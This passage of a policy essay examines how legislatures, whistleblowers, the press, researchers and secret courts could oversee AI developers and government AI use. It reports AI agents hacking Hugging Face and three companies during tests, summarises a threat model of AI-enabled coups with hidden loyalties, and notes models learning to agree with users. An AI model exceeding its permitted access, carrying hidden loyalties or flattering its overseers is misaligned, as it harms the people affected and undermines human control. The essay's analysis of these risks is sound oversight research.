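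Committees also compete for jurisdiction. A single episode like the June order can involve the committees that supervise export controls, commerce, intelligence and the armed forces. Hickenlooper (2026) proposed a select committee on AI in a letter to the two candidates for Senate majority leader. One of them, Chris Van Hollen, favoured a joint committee of both chambers (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*), but he lost to Schumer, who has not taken a position. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said that taking AI away from existing committees "makes no sense" (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI*). Ron Wyden, who is due to chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see the details first.

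Cruz has a point, because existing committees have staff who already know the agencies. Having several committees also gives a complaint more than one chance of a hearing. But each committee can leave the hard work to the others, as duplicate agencies can in Ting's model, and officials can tire of answering the same questions. The 9/11 Commission found in 2004 that leaders of the new Department of Homeland Security appeared before 88 committees and subcommittees. A select committee that could issue subpoenas but not write bills would be less of a threat to the chairs of existing committees, and it could examine all of an episode like the June order.

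The hardest criticism to answer is that legislatures are slow. The law that tightened aircraft certification came more than 21 months after the second 737 MAX crash. If Congress took as long after the June order, it would finish in March 2028. AP reports that a campaign group called Irreplaceable wants to halt all frontier development, partly to give Congress time to write good laws. Less drastically, Congress could set the overseer's aims in law and let the overseer update the tests itself, but require it to send each change to the committees before the change takes effect. A committee that disliked a change could then call a hearing within days, without waiting for a new statute.

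## The press, researchers and whistleblowers

A committee can call a hearing within days, but only if somebody tells it what has gone wrong. If an official clears a dangerous model as a favour, perhaps a dozen people at the overseer and the company will know. Legislators, judges and voters depend on one of those people talking or an outside researcher finding the danger, and then usually on a journalist reporting it.

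### From disclosure to official response

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that its systems had been broken into, but it did not yet know who was responsible. Five days later OpenAI admitted that its agent had done it during a test for which the company had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had hacked three companies during tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

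Officials took longer to respond. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 15 November, accusing the company of misleading the public and knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the department's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). No court has yet ruled on those claims. The lawsuit came 122 days after the first announcement, which is fairly quick for a government. The victim was a separate company with its own records and no reason to protect OpenAI, which helped.

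Most dangers that a company finds in its own laboratory have not yet harmed anyone outside it, so only an insider can report them. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, which put nearly $2 million of his shares at risk. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) note in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the company backed down after press coverage, while the law offered him little protection. A month later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for a right to warn the public. Congress has still not passed a law in response.

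A general warning gives officials less to act on than a documented incident does. Shortly before the November elections, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned publicly that AI could threaten human existence. The only AI-related bill due for a House vote the following week concerned data centres' electricity costs, and it passed 417 to 3 (Financial Express' *Trump’s ‘next oil’ boom targeted in new US bill*).

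### What exposure does to politicians

Some of the best evidence on publicity comes from Brazil. In 2003 the federal government began choosing municipalities by public lottery and auditing how they spent federal money. It sent 10 to 15 auditors to each for about ten days, then published their findings. By chance, some reports came out before the October 2004 elections and others afterwards, so Ferraz and Finan could compare 205 first-term mayors with early reports and 168 with late ones (*Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, 2008).

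On average, the early reports made little difference. Mayors with early reports won re-election 3.6 percentage points less often, but the margin of error runs from a 14-point fall to a 7-point rise. Voters already expected some corruption, so early reports hurt some mayors and helped others. Where auditors had found two corrupt practices, early publication cut the mayor's chance of re-election by 7 points, from about 41%, and where they had found three, by almost 14. In towns with one local radio station, a report of two corrupt practices cut the mayor's chance by 11 points, while a clean report in a town with local radio raised it by 17.

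The lottery did not decide which towns had radio stations, so those towns may differ in other ways. The radio result held when Ferraz and Finan controlled for differences such as education and political competition. Their study shows that voters removed corrupt mayors, but it doesn't show whether mayors became more honest. In a 2018 follow-up with Eric Avis, they found that a past audit reduced later corruption by about 8%, mostly because it increased the legal and other non-electoral risks of corruption.

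In *Press Coverage and Political Accountability*, Snyder and Strömberg (2010) studied members of the US House by using the poor match between newspaper markets and congressional districts. They could not simply compare well-covered members with neglected ones, because voters who care about politics may produce both more coverage and better representatives. One Missouri district contained 93% of the St. Joseph News-Press's readers and 18% of The Kansas City Star's. A county in that district where the two papers sold equally well would score about 0.56 on their measure (0.5 × 0.93 + 0.5 × 0.18), while a county that read only the Star would score 0.18. When legislators redraw the districts, a county's score can change even if its newspapers and residents stay the same.

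Snyder and Strömberg studied 161 newspapers from 1991 to 2002 and found that papers write more about a representative when more of their readers live in the district. Where newspaper markets and districts overlapped little, voters were less able to name their representative. Those representatives testified at fewer hearings and voted with their party more often, and their areas received less federal money. The study's data end in 2004, before much of the decline of local newspapers, and extra money for one district is not obviously good for the country.

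Both studies are about politicians whom local voters can remove. The head of CAISI is not elected, so press exposure has to work through the president, a court or a congressional committee. The Brazilian reports were also official, specific and public. Under the White House Accord, outside auditors report to a committee of the company's own directors, so the press has no such reports to cover.

### Legal protection for insiders

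Employees uncover a good deal of corporate wrongdoing and often suffer for it. In 2010 Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees revealed 17% of them, journalists 13%, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. In 82% of the cases where the employee was named, that person reported being fired, resigning under pressure or losing responsibilities.

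American law mostly protects private-sector employees who report illegal conduct, but many of the worst AI dangers don't involve any. SB 53, which the California Legislature passed in 2025, partly fills this gap for employees of companies that train the largest models. If a protected employee shows that reporting a danger contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the employee who made the report, and update their directors every quarter.

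The whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 leave out many of the people most likely to see a problem. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators removed contractors from the bill, though companies often hire outsiders to test their models. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that critics had wanted stronger safeguards. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that a risk of 49 deaths would fall below the law's threshold, and that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law. The institute does credit the act with letting any employee safely tell the authorities that a company has made false statements about its safety practices.

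SB 53 is weakest where the government is involved. It excludes risks from lawful federal activity and does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. An engineer worried about a military use of a model might therefore lose whistleblower protection because of a Pentagon contract.

Senator Chuck Grassley's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would cover more people and more dangers. It would protect employees who report a danger they reasonably believe exists, even if they are mistaken.

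| | California's SB 53 | Federal bill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can report a danger that breaks no law | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Current and former employees and contractors |
| How serious it must be | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | A "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security |
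| Whom they can tell | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers |
| Remedy | State court, with early injunctions; state fines of up to $10,000 | Labor Department, then possibly federal court; reinstatement and double back pay |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January | Pending |

Suppose a developer dismisses a contract chemist on 1 March 2027 for telling a senator that a model gives substantial help with a nerve agent. She complains to the Labor Department the same day. If the department has made no final decision by 28 August, 180 days later, she can sue the company in federal court and ask for a jury. If she earned $300,000 a year and wins after two years out of work, the company owes her $1.2 million in back pay, double what she lost, plus interest and legal costs. The company cannot force her into private arbitration,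 even if she signed an agreement to arbitrate.

The 180-day rule stops a hostile administration from stalling the complaint indefinitely. Asterisk concedes that the department could instead rush out a badly reasoned rejection before the deadline. The whistleblower would then have to appeal within the department and then to an appeals court, without a jury, but the administration would at least have put its position on record.

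In late September Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). He and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. By mid-November the defence bill was also in trouble over military spending and Iran (Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026)). Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January will have to be reintroduced. The whistleblower bill has Democratic sponsors, so the new majority may well revive it.

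Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill protects someone who goes straight to a newspaper, although press coverage made OpenAI back down in 2024. There is a case for making people try officials first, since a regulator can check a claim without publishing a dangerous technique. The EU's whistleblower directive offers a sensible compromise by protecting people who go public if the danger is imminent, or if they reported the problem and the authorities failed to act in time, usually within three months. Since August 2026 it has also covered breaches of the AI Act.

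The federal bill covers private employers, so it would not protect a CAISI tester whose superiors suppress a finding. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 protects most civil servants who report a substantial and specific danger, including to Congress. They take complaints of retaliation to the Office of Special Counsel and the Merit Systems Protection Board, but in February 2025 President Trump dismissed the special counsel, Hampton Dellinger, and a board member, Cathy Harris. A tester with evidence against the administration would probably do better to take it to a congressional committee run by the other party.

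AI workers can also take their concerns to state officials. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, has invited them to file confidential complaints through a secure website, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*. From 1 January 2027 she will also be able to enforce the state's RAISE Act, which requires large developers to publish their safety measures and report incidents promptly.

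### Researchers who can look for themselves

Outside researchers can find some dangerous behaviour without an insider's help, because anyone with an account can question a public model. But they need deeper access, which the company controls, to find out what a model could do without its safety filters.

Even ordinary testing can lose a researcher their account. Trying to make a chatbot explain how to make a nerve agent, for example, breaks most companies' terms of use. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies for a "safe harbour", a promise not to suspend or sue researchers who test in good faith and follow rules on disclosure. Hundreds of researchers signed a letter supporting the proposal. American officials have helped only in part. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main computer crime law, but companies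 can still sue. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption from copyright law for testing AI models for bias and other harms, reasoning that the law was not the main obstacle.

A company that chooses its own testers can exclude its critics. The EU's Digital Services Act avoids this for the largest social media platforms and search engines. Researchers apply to a national regulator, which checks their independence and security, and the platform must then give them the data. The same method could work for frontier models, with the overseer approving the researchers and the company paying for their use of the model.

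Researchers lack money more than permission. The 2026 spending package included $30 million for the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives academics computing power (Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Split equally among 300 teams, that would be $100,000 each. Three months later the White House proposed cutting the National Science Foundation, which runs the pilot (Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *April 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). SB 53 sets out plans for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, but that part takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

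Researchers without public money often turn to the companies for funding. The best evidence on how company funding affects results comes from medicine. A 2017 Cochrane review found that drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers were 27% more likely than others to report favourable results. In January 2025 Epoch AI, an AI research group, apologised for not being open about OpenAI's role in its benchmark of hard mathematics problems. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and could see most of the problems, and some of the mathematicians who wrote them had not known this.

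An oversight body funded by a company can still be useful. *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, a Just Security article by a founding member of Meta's Oversight Board, describes how that board reviews Meta's decisions to remove posts. Meta pays all of the board's costs through a trust and chose many of its first members, but the board now recruits its own. Its rulings on individual posts bind the company, while its broader recommendations do not. The article proposes an industry-wide fund so that no single company can cut off the money. A similar board for AI would also need its own testers, because judging a model takes far more technical work than judging a post.

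### Three scientific panels

Governments have set up panels of scientists partly to get advice that does not come from industry. The panels differ mainly in whether they can trigger any action.

| Panel | Who chooses the members? | What can it do? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act's scientific panel | European Commission | Send the AI Office a formal alert about a model |
| International AI Safety Report | Governments and international bodies nominate advisers; the chair leads the writing | Publish a review of the evidence |
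| UN scientific panel on AI | General Assembly, from the secretary-general's list | Publish an annual report |

Only the EU panel has a formal link to an enforcer. It has up to 60 members, who must be independent of AI developers. If they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, they can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" with their reasons. They can also ask the Commission to demand information from a company. But the Commission appoints the panel and does not have to act on an alert. Requiring the Commission to publish each alert and its own response after 60 days, with any dangerous details removed, would make it harder to ignore an alert quietly.

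The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, and the British government pays for its secretariat. Thirty countries nominated advisers for the first edition in January 2025, but the writers kept control of the text. The second edition came out in February 2026 without the backing of the United States. The report relies mostly on published evidence, so people can use it to correct a minister who misstates the research, but it is unlikely to reveal a concealed test result.

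The UN panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity and must declare conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. That broad support gives the panel some protection from any one government, but its reports must not prescribe policy, and it has no right to inspect a model.

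### Pressure on the press

Without journalists, the public would not have seen the June export-control letter and would know little about the administration's testing framework. Asterisk accuses the president and his allies of punishing critics by suing the press and threatening to revoke broadcasters' licences.

In July 2025 Paramount, which owns the broadcaster CBS, paid $16 million to settle a lawsuit in which Trump accused CBS of deceptively editing an interview with his election opponent. Paramount needed the FCC's approval for a merger at the time and received it about three weeks later. The company said the settlement and the merger were unrelated. That September the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, threatened action against stations over remarks by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel, and ABC took Kimmel's show off the air for almost a week. Carr argued that broadcasters use public airwaves and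 must serve the public interest. Broadcasters do have that duty, but it is dangerous for an official to use it to object to a particular joke.

Newspapers and websites, which produce most reporting on AI policy, don't need a licence that the government could revoke. A public official who sues them for libel must prove that they knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility, though defending even a weak case can cost millions. Their sources are easier to frighten. In January 2026 FBI agents searched the home of a Washington Post reporter and took her devices while investigating a government contractor over classified documents. The government has a legitimate interest in stopping leaks of classified information, but such searches could also deter officials from revealing abuses at an AI overseer.

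Regulators and companies can also put pressure on critics. BaFin, which was mistaken about Wirecard, filed a criminal complaint against the journalists investigating the company. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed several non-profit groups that had criticised it, saying it wanted to know whether Elon Musk, its opponent in a lawsuit, was behind them. One of the groups, Encode, called this intimidation. News companies have their own interests, since some sell their articles to AI developers and others are suing those developers. Vox Media announced a licensing deal with OpenAI less than two weeks after its site Vox broke the story of OpenAI's exit agreements.

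An overseer can reduce the need for leaks by publishing a log of its decisions. If CAISI listed every model it had tested, with the date and outcome, a reporter could ask why one company had waited four months and another two weeks, without anyone risking a job to reveal the difference.

### When a disclosure is wrong or dangerous

Insiders can be sincere and still be wrong. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine told The Washington Post that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Google and most experts disagreed, and the company fired him for breaking its confidentiality rules. His claim did little harm, but a wrong claim about a weapon could take a useful product off the market. If Anthropic's account of what happened in June is right, Amazon's report about Fable 5 had roughly that effect. Disclosures are safer when they include what another laboratory needs to reproduce the finding,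 such as the prompts and the model version.

An accurate disclosure can also be dangerous. In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, reported that they had changed their drug-discovery software to look for poisons. In under six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers published the warning but left out details that would have helped others copy the work.

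Security researchers usually tell the company about a flaw first and publish after a fixed period, often 90 days, so that the company has time to fix it but cannot suppress the report. This practice suits flaws in a model that a company runs on its own servers, but it works poorly for an open model, whose users may never install the fix. Evidence that an official delayed a rival's approval or suppressed a test result rarely contains a dangerous technique, so a journalist can usually publish it immediately.

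## Secret testing and the state's own use of AI

Journalists can usually publish evidence that an official favoured one company, but not if the evidence is a state secret. The cyber benchmark that decides which models fall under Executive Order 14409 is classified, so a developer that suspects unfair treatment cannot compare its score with a rival's. Secrecy also shields soldiers, spies and police from scrutiny when they use AI. The people they watch or target rarely find out, and neither the press nor most judges can see the records.

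### When the tester wants to use the model

Secrecy matters more when the agencies keeping the secrets have an interest in the results. The NSA breaks into foreign computer systems as well as defending American ones. If its testers discover that a new model can find unknown flaws in common software, they can warn the software's makers or keep quiet and use the flaws for spying. The agency reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years and warned Microsoft only after losing control of the tool that exploited it. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack used that tool to disable computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals.

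An agency in this position might delay a model's release to reserve the model's abilities for its own use, or clear a model without telling the developer about a weakness the agency hopes to exploit. A military customer has a different conflict of interest, because it may want a model to refuse less often than a safety overseer would want.

*Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, from the research group Forethought, notes that the US military reportedly used Claude in the raid on Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and for targeting in Iran. Developers can do little to monitor such use because government contracts often forbid them to keep any data. The contracts also settle questions that legislatures would normally debate. Goodwin and Salem (2026), in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government 'for the People'?*, object that the public has no say in these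 contracts. Patel (2025), in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, reviews a book by the law professor Ashley Deeks. The "double black box" is an opaque model inside an opaque institution.

Secret surveillance posed much the same problem decades earlier, and the United States and Britain set up several kinds of institutions to deal with it.

| Body | Members | When it acts | Can it stop an agency? |
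| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court | 11 federal judges | Before surveillance starts | Yes |
| US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Five people from both parties | Mostly afterwards | No |
| Congressional intelligence committees | Legislators from both parties | Mostly afterwards | Only by changing laws or budgets |
| UK judicial commissioners | Serving and retired senior judges | Before a warrant takes effect | Yes |

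### A court that hears one side

Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) in 1978 to approve the surveillance of spies and other foreign agents. The chief justice chooses its members from among federal judges. A government lawyer applies for an order, and normally nobody argues for the target, because a target who was warned would switch telephones. Police apply for search warrants in the same one-sided way, but a defendant can challenge a warrant later at trial. Most targets of intelligence surveillance never learn about it.

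Outsiders who suspect they are under surveillance have trouble suing, because the government can invoke the state secrets privilege to keep evidence out of court. The privilege ended a lawsuit by the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, over the NSA's searches of internet traffic (Reason, 2023).

The court's judges intervene more often than its approval rate suggests. The Department of Justice (1997) reported that they granted all 839 applications in 1996 without changing any. For 2025, the Department of Justice (2026) counted no refusals and only eight changes among 250 final applications that included electronic surveillance. But the government must show the judges a draft at least seven days in advance, and it often rewrites or drops the draft after they object. The judiciary's figures, which are based on the drafts, show that the judges changed 82 of 257 proposed orders in 2025,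 refused 15 in part and refused three outright. They therefore intervened in 39% of cases, up from about a quarter in 2024.

The drafts give a fairer picture of the court's work, but a judge can object only to faults that are visible in the application. In 2016 and 2017 the court approved four applications to watch Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's campaign. The Justice Department's inspector general later found 17 significant errors and omissions in those applications, which the judges could not have spotted without the FBI's files.

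One-sided hearings are more dangerous when the judges have to decide what a law means. From 2006 the court accepted that a statute allowing the FBI to obtain records "relevant" to an investigation covered almost every American's telephone records. More than a dozen judges renewed the orders. According to the ACLU, the programme had been secret for nearly a decade when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, exposed it in 2013. In 2015 an ordinary appeals court that heard both sides ruled that the statute did not allow the programme.

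Congress responded in 2015 by requiring the court to appoint an outside lawyer, called an amicus, when an application raises a new or significant legal question, unless the judges find it inappropriate. A 2024 law extended the requirement to the yearly review of Section 702, which lets agencies collect foreigners' communications abroad without a warrant and also picks up messages from Americans. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts reports seven appointments in 2024, shared among five lawyers, out of 352 applications. That seems reasonable, since most applications concern facts about one target and raise no new legal question.

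The court does catch serious problems. On 17 March 2026 it issued a ruling, still secret, on tools that let analysts filter Section 702 data. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*, citing Wired and The New York Times, reports that the judges objected that staff could reach Americans' messages without the approval, written reasons and records that the law requires. The judges reportedly ordered changes to the filters but authorised another year of collection.

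The filters also made the search statistics unreliable. AP's *Report finds big drop in FBI's use of intelligence database* (2025) gives 57,094 FBI searches for Americans in 2023 and 5,518 in 2024. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, a commentary hostile to the programme, points out that agencies did not log filtered results as searches, so auditors never reviewed them. If staff were already filtering in 2024, the real drop was smaller than these figures suggest. AI will make this worse, because an analyst who asks a model to summarise a foreign suspect's contacts may receive an American's messages without typing any American's name.

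### A watchdog without a quorum

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews counterterrorism programmes. The president nominates its five members, no more than three from one party, and the Senate confirms them for six-year terms. They can read secret files but cannot order an agency to do anything.

In January 2014 the board found, by three votes to two, that the telephone-records programme had no adequate legal basis. It also knew of no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation, a conclusion it reached by checking the agencies' own success stories. But the board had not discovered the programme, and it had no members for more than four years before August 2012. Just Security attributes the board's mixed record to a small budget, weak powers and repeated trouble reaching a quorum, the minimum number of members it needs to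 act.

In January 2025 President Trump dismissed two of the board's Democrats, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, just as the chair was due to leave. That left one member, a Republican. According to The Record, she could not open or close projects, though the staff could continue work already approved.

LeBlanc and Felten sued, and a federal judge reinstated them in May 2025. He found in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* that the board cannot bind anybody, so it does not use the kind of executive power that the president must control. In July the D.C. Circuit (2025) put his ruling on hold and rejected the argument that the public needed a board with a quorum. Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Firing of Federal Privacy Board Democrats Reinstated* explains the judges' reasoning that a statute protects such officials only if it explicitly limits their dismissal, and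 this one does not. The court then paused the appeal until the Supreme Court had decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, Bloomberg Law reported.

The D.C. Circuit heard the case in November 2026. *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that the members' lawyer argued Congress had shown its intent by moving the board out of the president's office and deleting a clause that said members served at the president's pleasure. Felten could not have stayed beyond January 2026 in any case, so the delay alone kept him from returning to his seat.

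The ruling will matter for AI because *Slaughter* left open whether Congress can protect officials who only investigate and report from removal. If the members lose because their statute doesn't expressly protect them, Congress can write clearer protection for a reviewer of AI tests. If they lose because the president must control even advisers, an independent reviewer will have to be outside the executive branch. Congress could also provide for the board's files and duties to pass to the Government Accountability Office if the board lacks a quorum for, say, 60 days.

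### Legislators who cannot repeat what they know

Each chamber of Congress has had an intelligence committee since the 1970s, when investigators revealed that intelligence agencies had spied illegally on Americans. Members can read about secret programmes and influence their budgets.

The Senate committee's most thorough inquiry concerned the CIA's detention of terrorism suspects after 2001. Committee staff reviewed more than six million pages of CIA records. The summary, published in December 2014, reported that the CIA had treated prisoners more brutally than it had told Congress. At least 26 of the 119 people it held had not met its own standard for detention. During the inquiry, CIA officers improperly searched the staff's computers, for which the agency's director apologised. The staff succeeded because they had the original cables, but the report came nearly six years after the programme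 ended.

More often, legislators know about a secret program but cannot tell the public. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked the director of national intelligence at a public hearing whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. The director said no, "not wittingly". Wyden knew that the NSA was collecting Americans' telephone records, but he could not contradict the director without revealing classified information.

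The Republican chairman and Democratic vice-chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked the administration to release the March ruling by 15 May 2026. *Wyden Statement on Trump Administration Ignoring Request from Senate Intelligence Committee Leadership*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office, says the administration ignored them. So Wyden (2026) described the findings in a classified letter and urged colleagues to read it in a secure room before voting on Section 702. The government then missed a legal deadline of 13 September for publishing the ruling or an unclassified summary. Such secrecy predates this administration. Schneier's *Sen. Wyden Warns of Another Section 702 Abuse* (2026) quotes Wyden on a separate secret legal matter that successive administrations had refused to declassify. The Intercept's *ACLU Wants Secret Surveillance Laws Made Public* (2016) cited a finding that the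 government was withholding 25 to 30 significant surveillance rulings and orders from 2003 to 2013.

Letting the power expire did not force publication either. Section 702 lapsed on 12 June, a day after the House rejected a short extension by 218 votes to 198. Collection continued because the court's March order allows it until March 2027. An expiry date on a secret AI power would also need to end the orders made under it.

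### Two signatures on a British warrant

In Britain, a minister signs the most intrusive surveillance warrants, but under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 a judicial commissioner must also approve them before they take effect. The commissioner considers whether the surveillance is necessary and proportionate. If the commissioner refuses, the minister can ask the chief commissioner to reconsider. In an emergency the minister can act alone, but the warrant lapses unless a commissioner approves it by the third working day.

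This "double lock" gives a judge a veto, which the American privacy board lacks. Its weakness is that the judge and the minister read the same application from the same agency. If each would approve 20% of abusive orders, as assumed earlier, and they share a judgement in nine cases out of ten and decide independently in the rest, together they approve 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 4%, or 18.4%. The second signature therefore barely lowers the approval rate.

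In 2019 MI5, Britain's domestic security service, told the chief commissioner, Adrian Fulford, that some of its computer systems broke the rules on copying and deleting intercepted data. MI5 staff had known of the risk for about three years, while ministers and judges kept approving warrants on the assurance that the service handled data lawfully. Fulford's inspectors then examined the systems, and the commissioners imposed stricter conditions on new warrants. In 2023 a tribunal found "very serious failings" at MI5. The inspectors, who could examine the systems directly, were more useful here than the requirement that a judge also approve each warrant.

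### Orders that need fewer people

An abusive order that courts and committees miss still needs people to carry it out, and some of them may refuse or leak it. On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Several commanders refused or stalled, and about two and a half hours after the declaration legislators voted 190 to 0 to end martial law.

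Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 Forethought report, that advanced AI could remove this safeguard. They describe three dangers. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to that leader. Someone inside a developer or government could build a hidden loyalty into systems that others then trust. A small group could have sole access to abilities, such as planning and cyberattack, that would otherwise require a large organisation.

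If an unlawful order needs 100 people, and each independently has a 5% chance of refusing or exposing it, the chance that all of them comply and stay silent is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. If AI does most of the work and only five people are needed, the chance rises to 77%. Miller Center's *Losing public law values* warns that AI may weaken leaks and friction between agencies as checks on national security officials.

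The calculation overstates how likely people are to refuse an order, because people watch one another and leaders pick loyal ones. In July 1942 the commander of a German police battalion of about 500 men let them opt out of shooting the Jewish inhabitants of Józefów, in occupied Poland. About a dozen did so at first, and the others killed some 1,500 people that day. A few refusals stop an order only if the work cannot continue without the people who refuse.

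AI could also be a better check than an official who is afraid to object. Forethought points out that AI systems write down their reasoning and leave records that other systems can search. Developers could also train them to refuse plainly illegal orders, an idea called law-following AI. But the people this is meant to restrain control the records and can order a version without the training. An AI system may also misread the law in the middle of a battle, and its refusals may reflect the judgement of a company that nobody elected. The D.C. Circuit judges who ruled against Anthropic had a similar worry about weapons that fail to engage. Human officials can also frustrate an elected government that is acting lawfully by delaying its orders.

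These objections are a reason to be selective, and Forethought's proposals mostly are. They include keeping logs of government AI use as federal records, automatically flagging suspicious behaviour to a court or committee, and letting national security staff take concerns to Congress. For weapons, Forethought suggests limiting the autonomous force that one person can command, or requiring several people to authorise its use. A Defense Department directive governs autonomous weapons, and the department could withdraw it at any time. Forethought accepts that some rules will slow adoption, which would be harmful if a hostile state adopted faster.

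The logging proposal depends on somebody reading the logs. A body like the FISC could receive the flags, but the March ruling suggests it would also need to control what counts as a reportable event.

### Asking Congress before deployment

In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, O'Keefe (2026) proposes that Congress pass an ordinary law approving each major government AI system before it is deployed. He compares this check to the Senate's confirmation of senior officials, reasoning that if one AI system can do the work of a department, its design matters as much as the choice of the department's head. Unlike confirmation, approval would require both chambers.

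Congress would list the uses of AI that need approval, such as criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military deployments inside the country. AI would be illegal for those uses unless a statute allowed it, though Congress would exempt narrow tools and prototype testing. To deploy any other system for these uses, the president would send Congress a description of the system, its safeguards, its test results and its permitted users. Committees would negotiate changes, and the approving law could set an expiry date and say which later modifications are acceptable. Officials who knowingly broke the ban, and vendors who knowingly helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties.

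O'Keefe's example is a system that combines purchased data, camera footage and mortgage applications, looks for crimes and recommends prosecutions. It might catch many criminals, but a malicious government could use it only against its opponents. Some of the data is already easy to obtain. In an April 2026 speech, Senator Ron Wyden complained that agencies buy data from brokers that they would otherwise need a warrant to demand (Office of Ron Wyden, 2026).

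Congress usually passes roughly 300 to 400 laws in a two-year term. If agencies proposed 50 systems a year, approving each in its own law would add at least a quarter to that number, so leaders would probably bundle the approvals into the annual defence bill, where few members would read them. O'Keefe concedes that Congress is gridlocked and suggests an AI research office with security-cleared staff, separate teams for each party and secure computers. The effect of gridlock would at least be predictable, because unapproved systems would stay switched off. That is tolerable for mass prosecution software but much less so for a tool that stops cyberattacks.

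Enacting the ban is the larger difficulty, because a president would have to sign a bill limiting presidential power or Congress would have to override a veto. One-party control would make approval easy just when abuse is most likely to go unexamined. His list also omits foreign operations, so it would not cover the reported uses in Venezuela and Iran.

### The official who only signs

Approval also means little if the person approving sees only what an AI system has prepared. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) compares the problem with imperial China, where the emperor held final authority but ministers and eunuchs controlled the information that reached him. In the Qin court, the chancellor Zhao Gao presented a deer, called it a horse, and later prosecuted officials who said it was a deer, after which nobody corrected him. Under the Tang dynasty, eunuchs who carried urgent documents came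 to decide which reports the emperor saw first. Niu's Ming example is about the influence of whoever writes the first draft, since a busy ruler tends to accept it.

Each has a modern version. A model trained on users' approval learns to agree with them, a search system determines which documents are treated as relevant, and an AI drafts the order. Suppose an overseer's director has an hour to decide on a halt order, with 10,000 test transcripts and a two-page AI summary. She has the legal authority to decide, but she can't read the transcripts in an hour, so her decision will depend largely on the summary.

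Niu also compared countries from 2016 to 2024 and found that those with more capable and more digital governments had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI industries. He suggests that such governments absorb failures internally, but they might instead have fewer failures, and public records don't show which explanation is right. The historical argument is therefore stronger than the statistical one.

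Niu's remedy is "auditable friction", deliberate pauses that leave a record. For the director, that could mean logging which transcripts the system retrieved, having a second system generate arguments against the order, and reading 20 transcripts chosen at random. At two minutes each, reading the transcripts would take 40 minutes of her hour.

### A reviewer for classified AI tests

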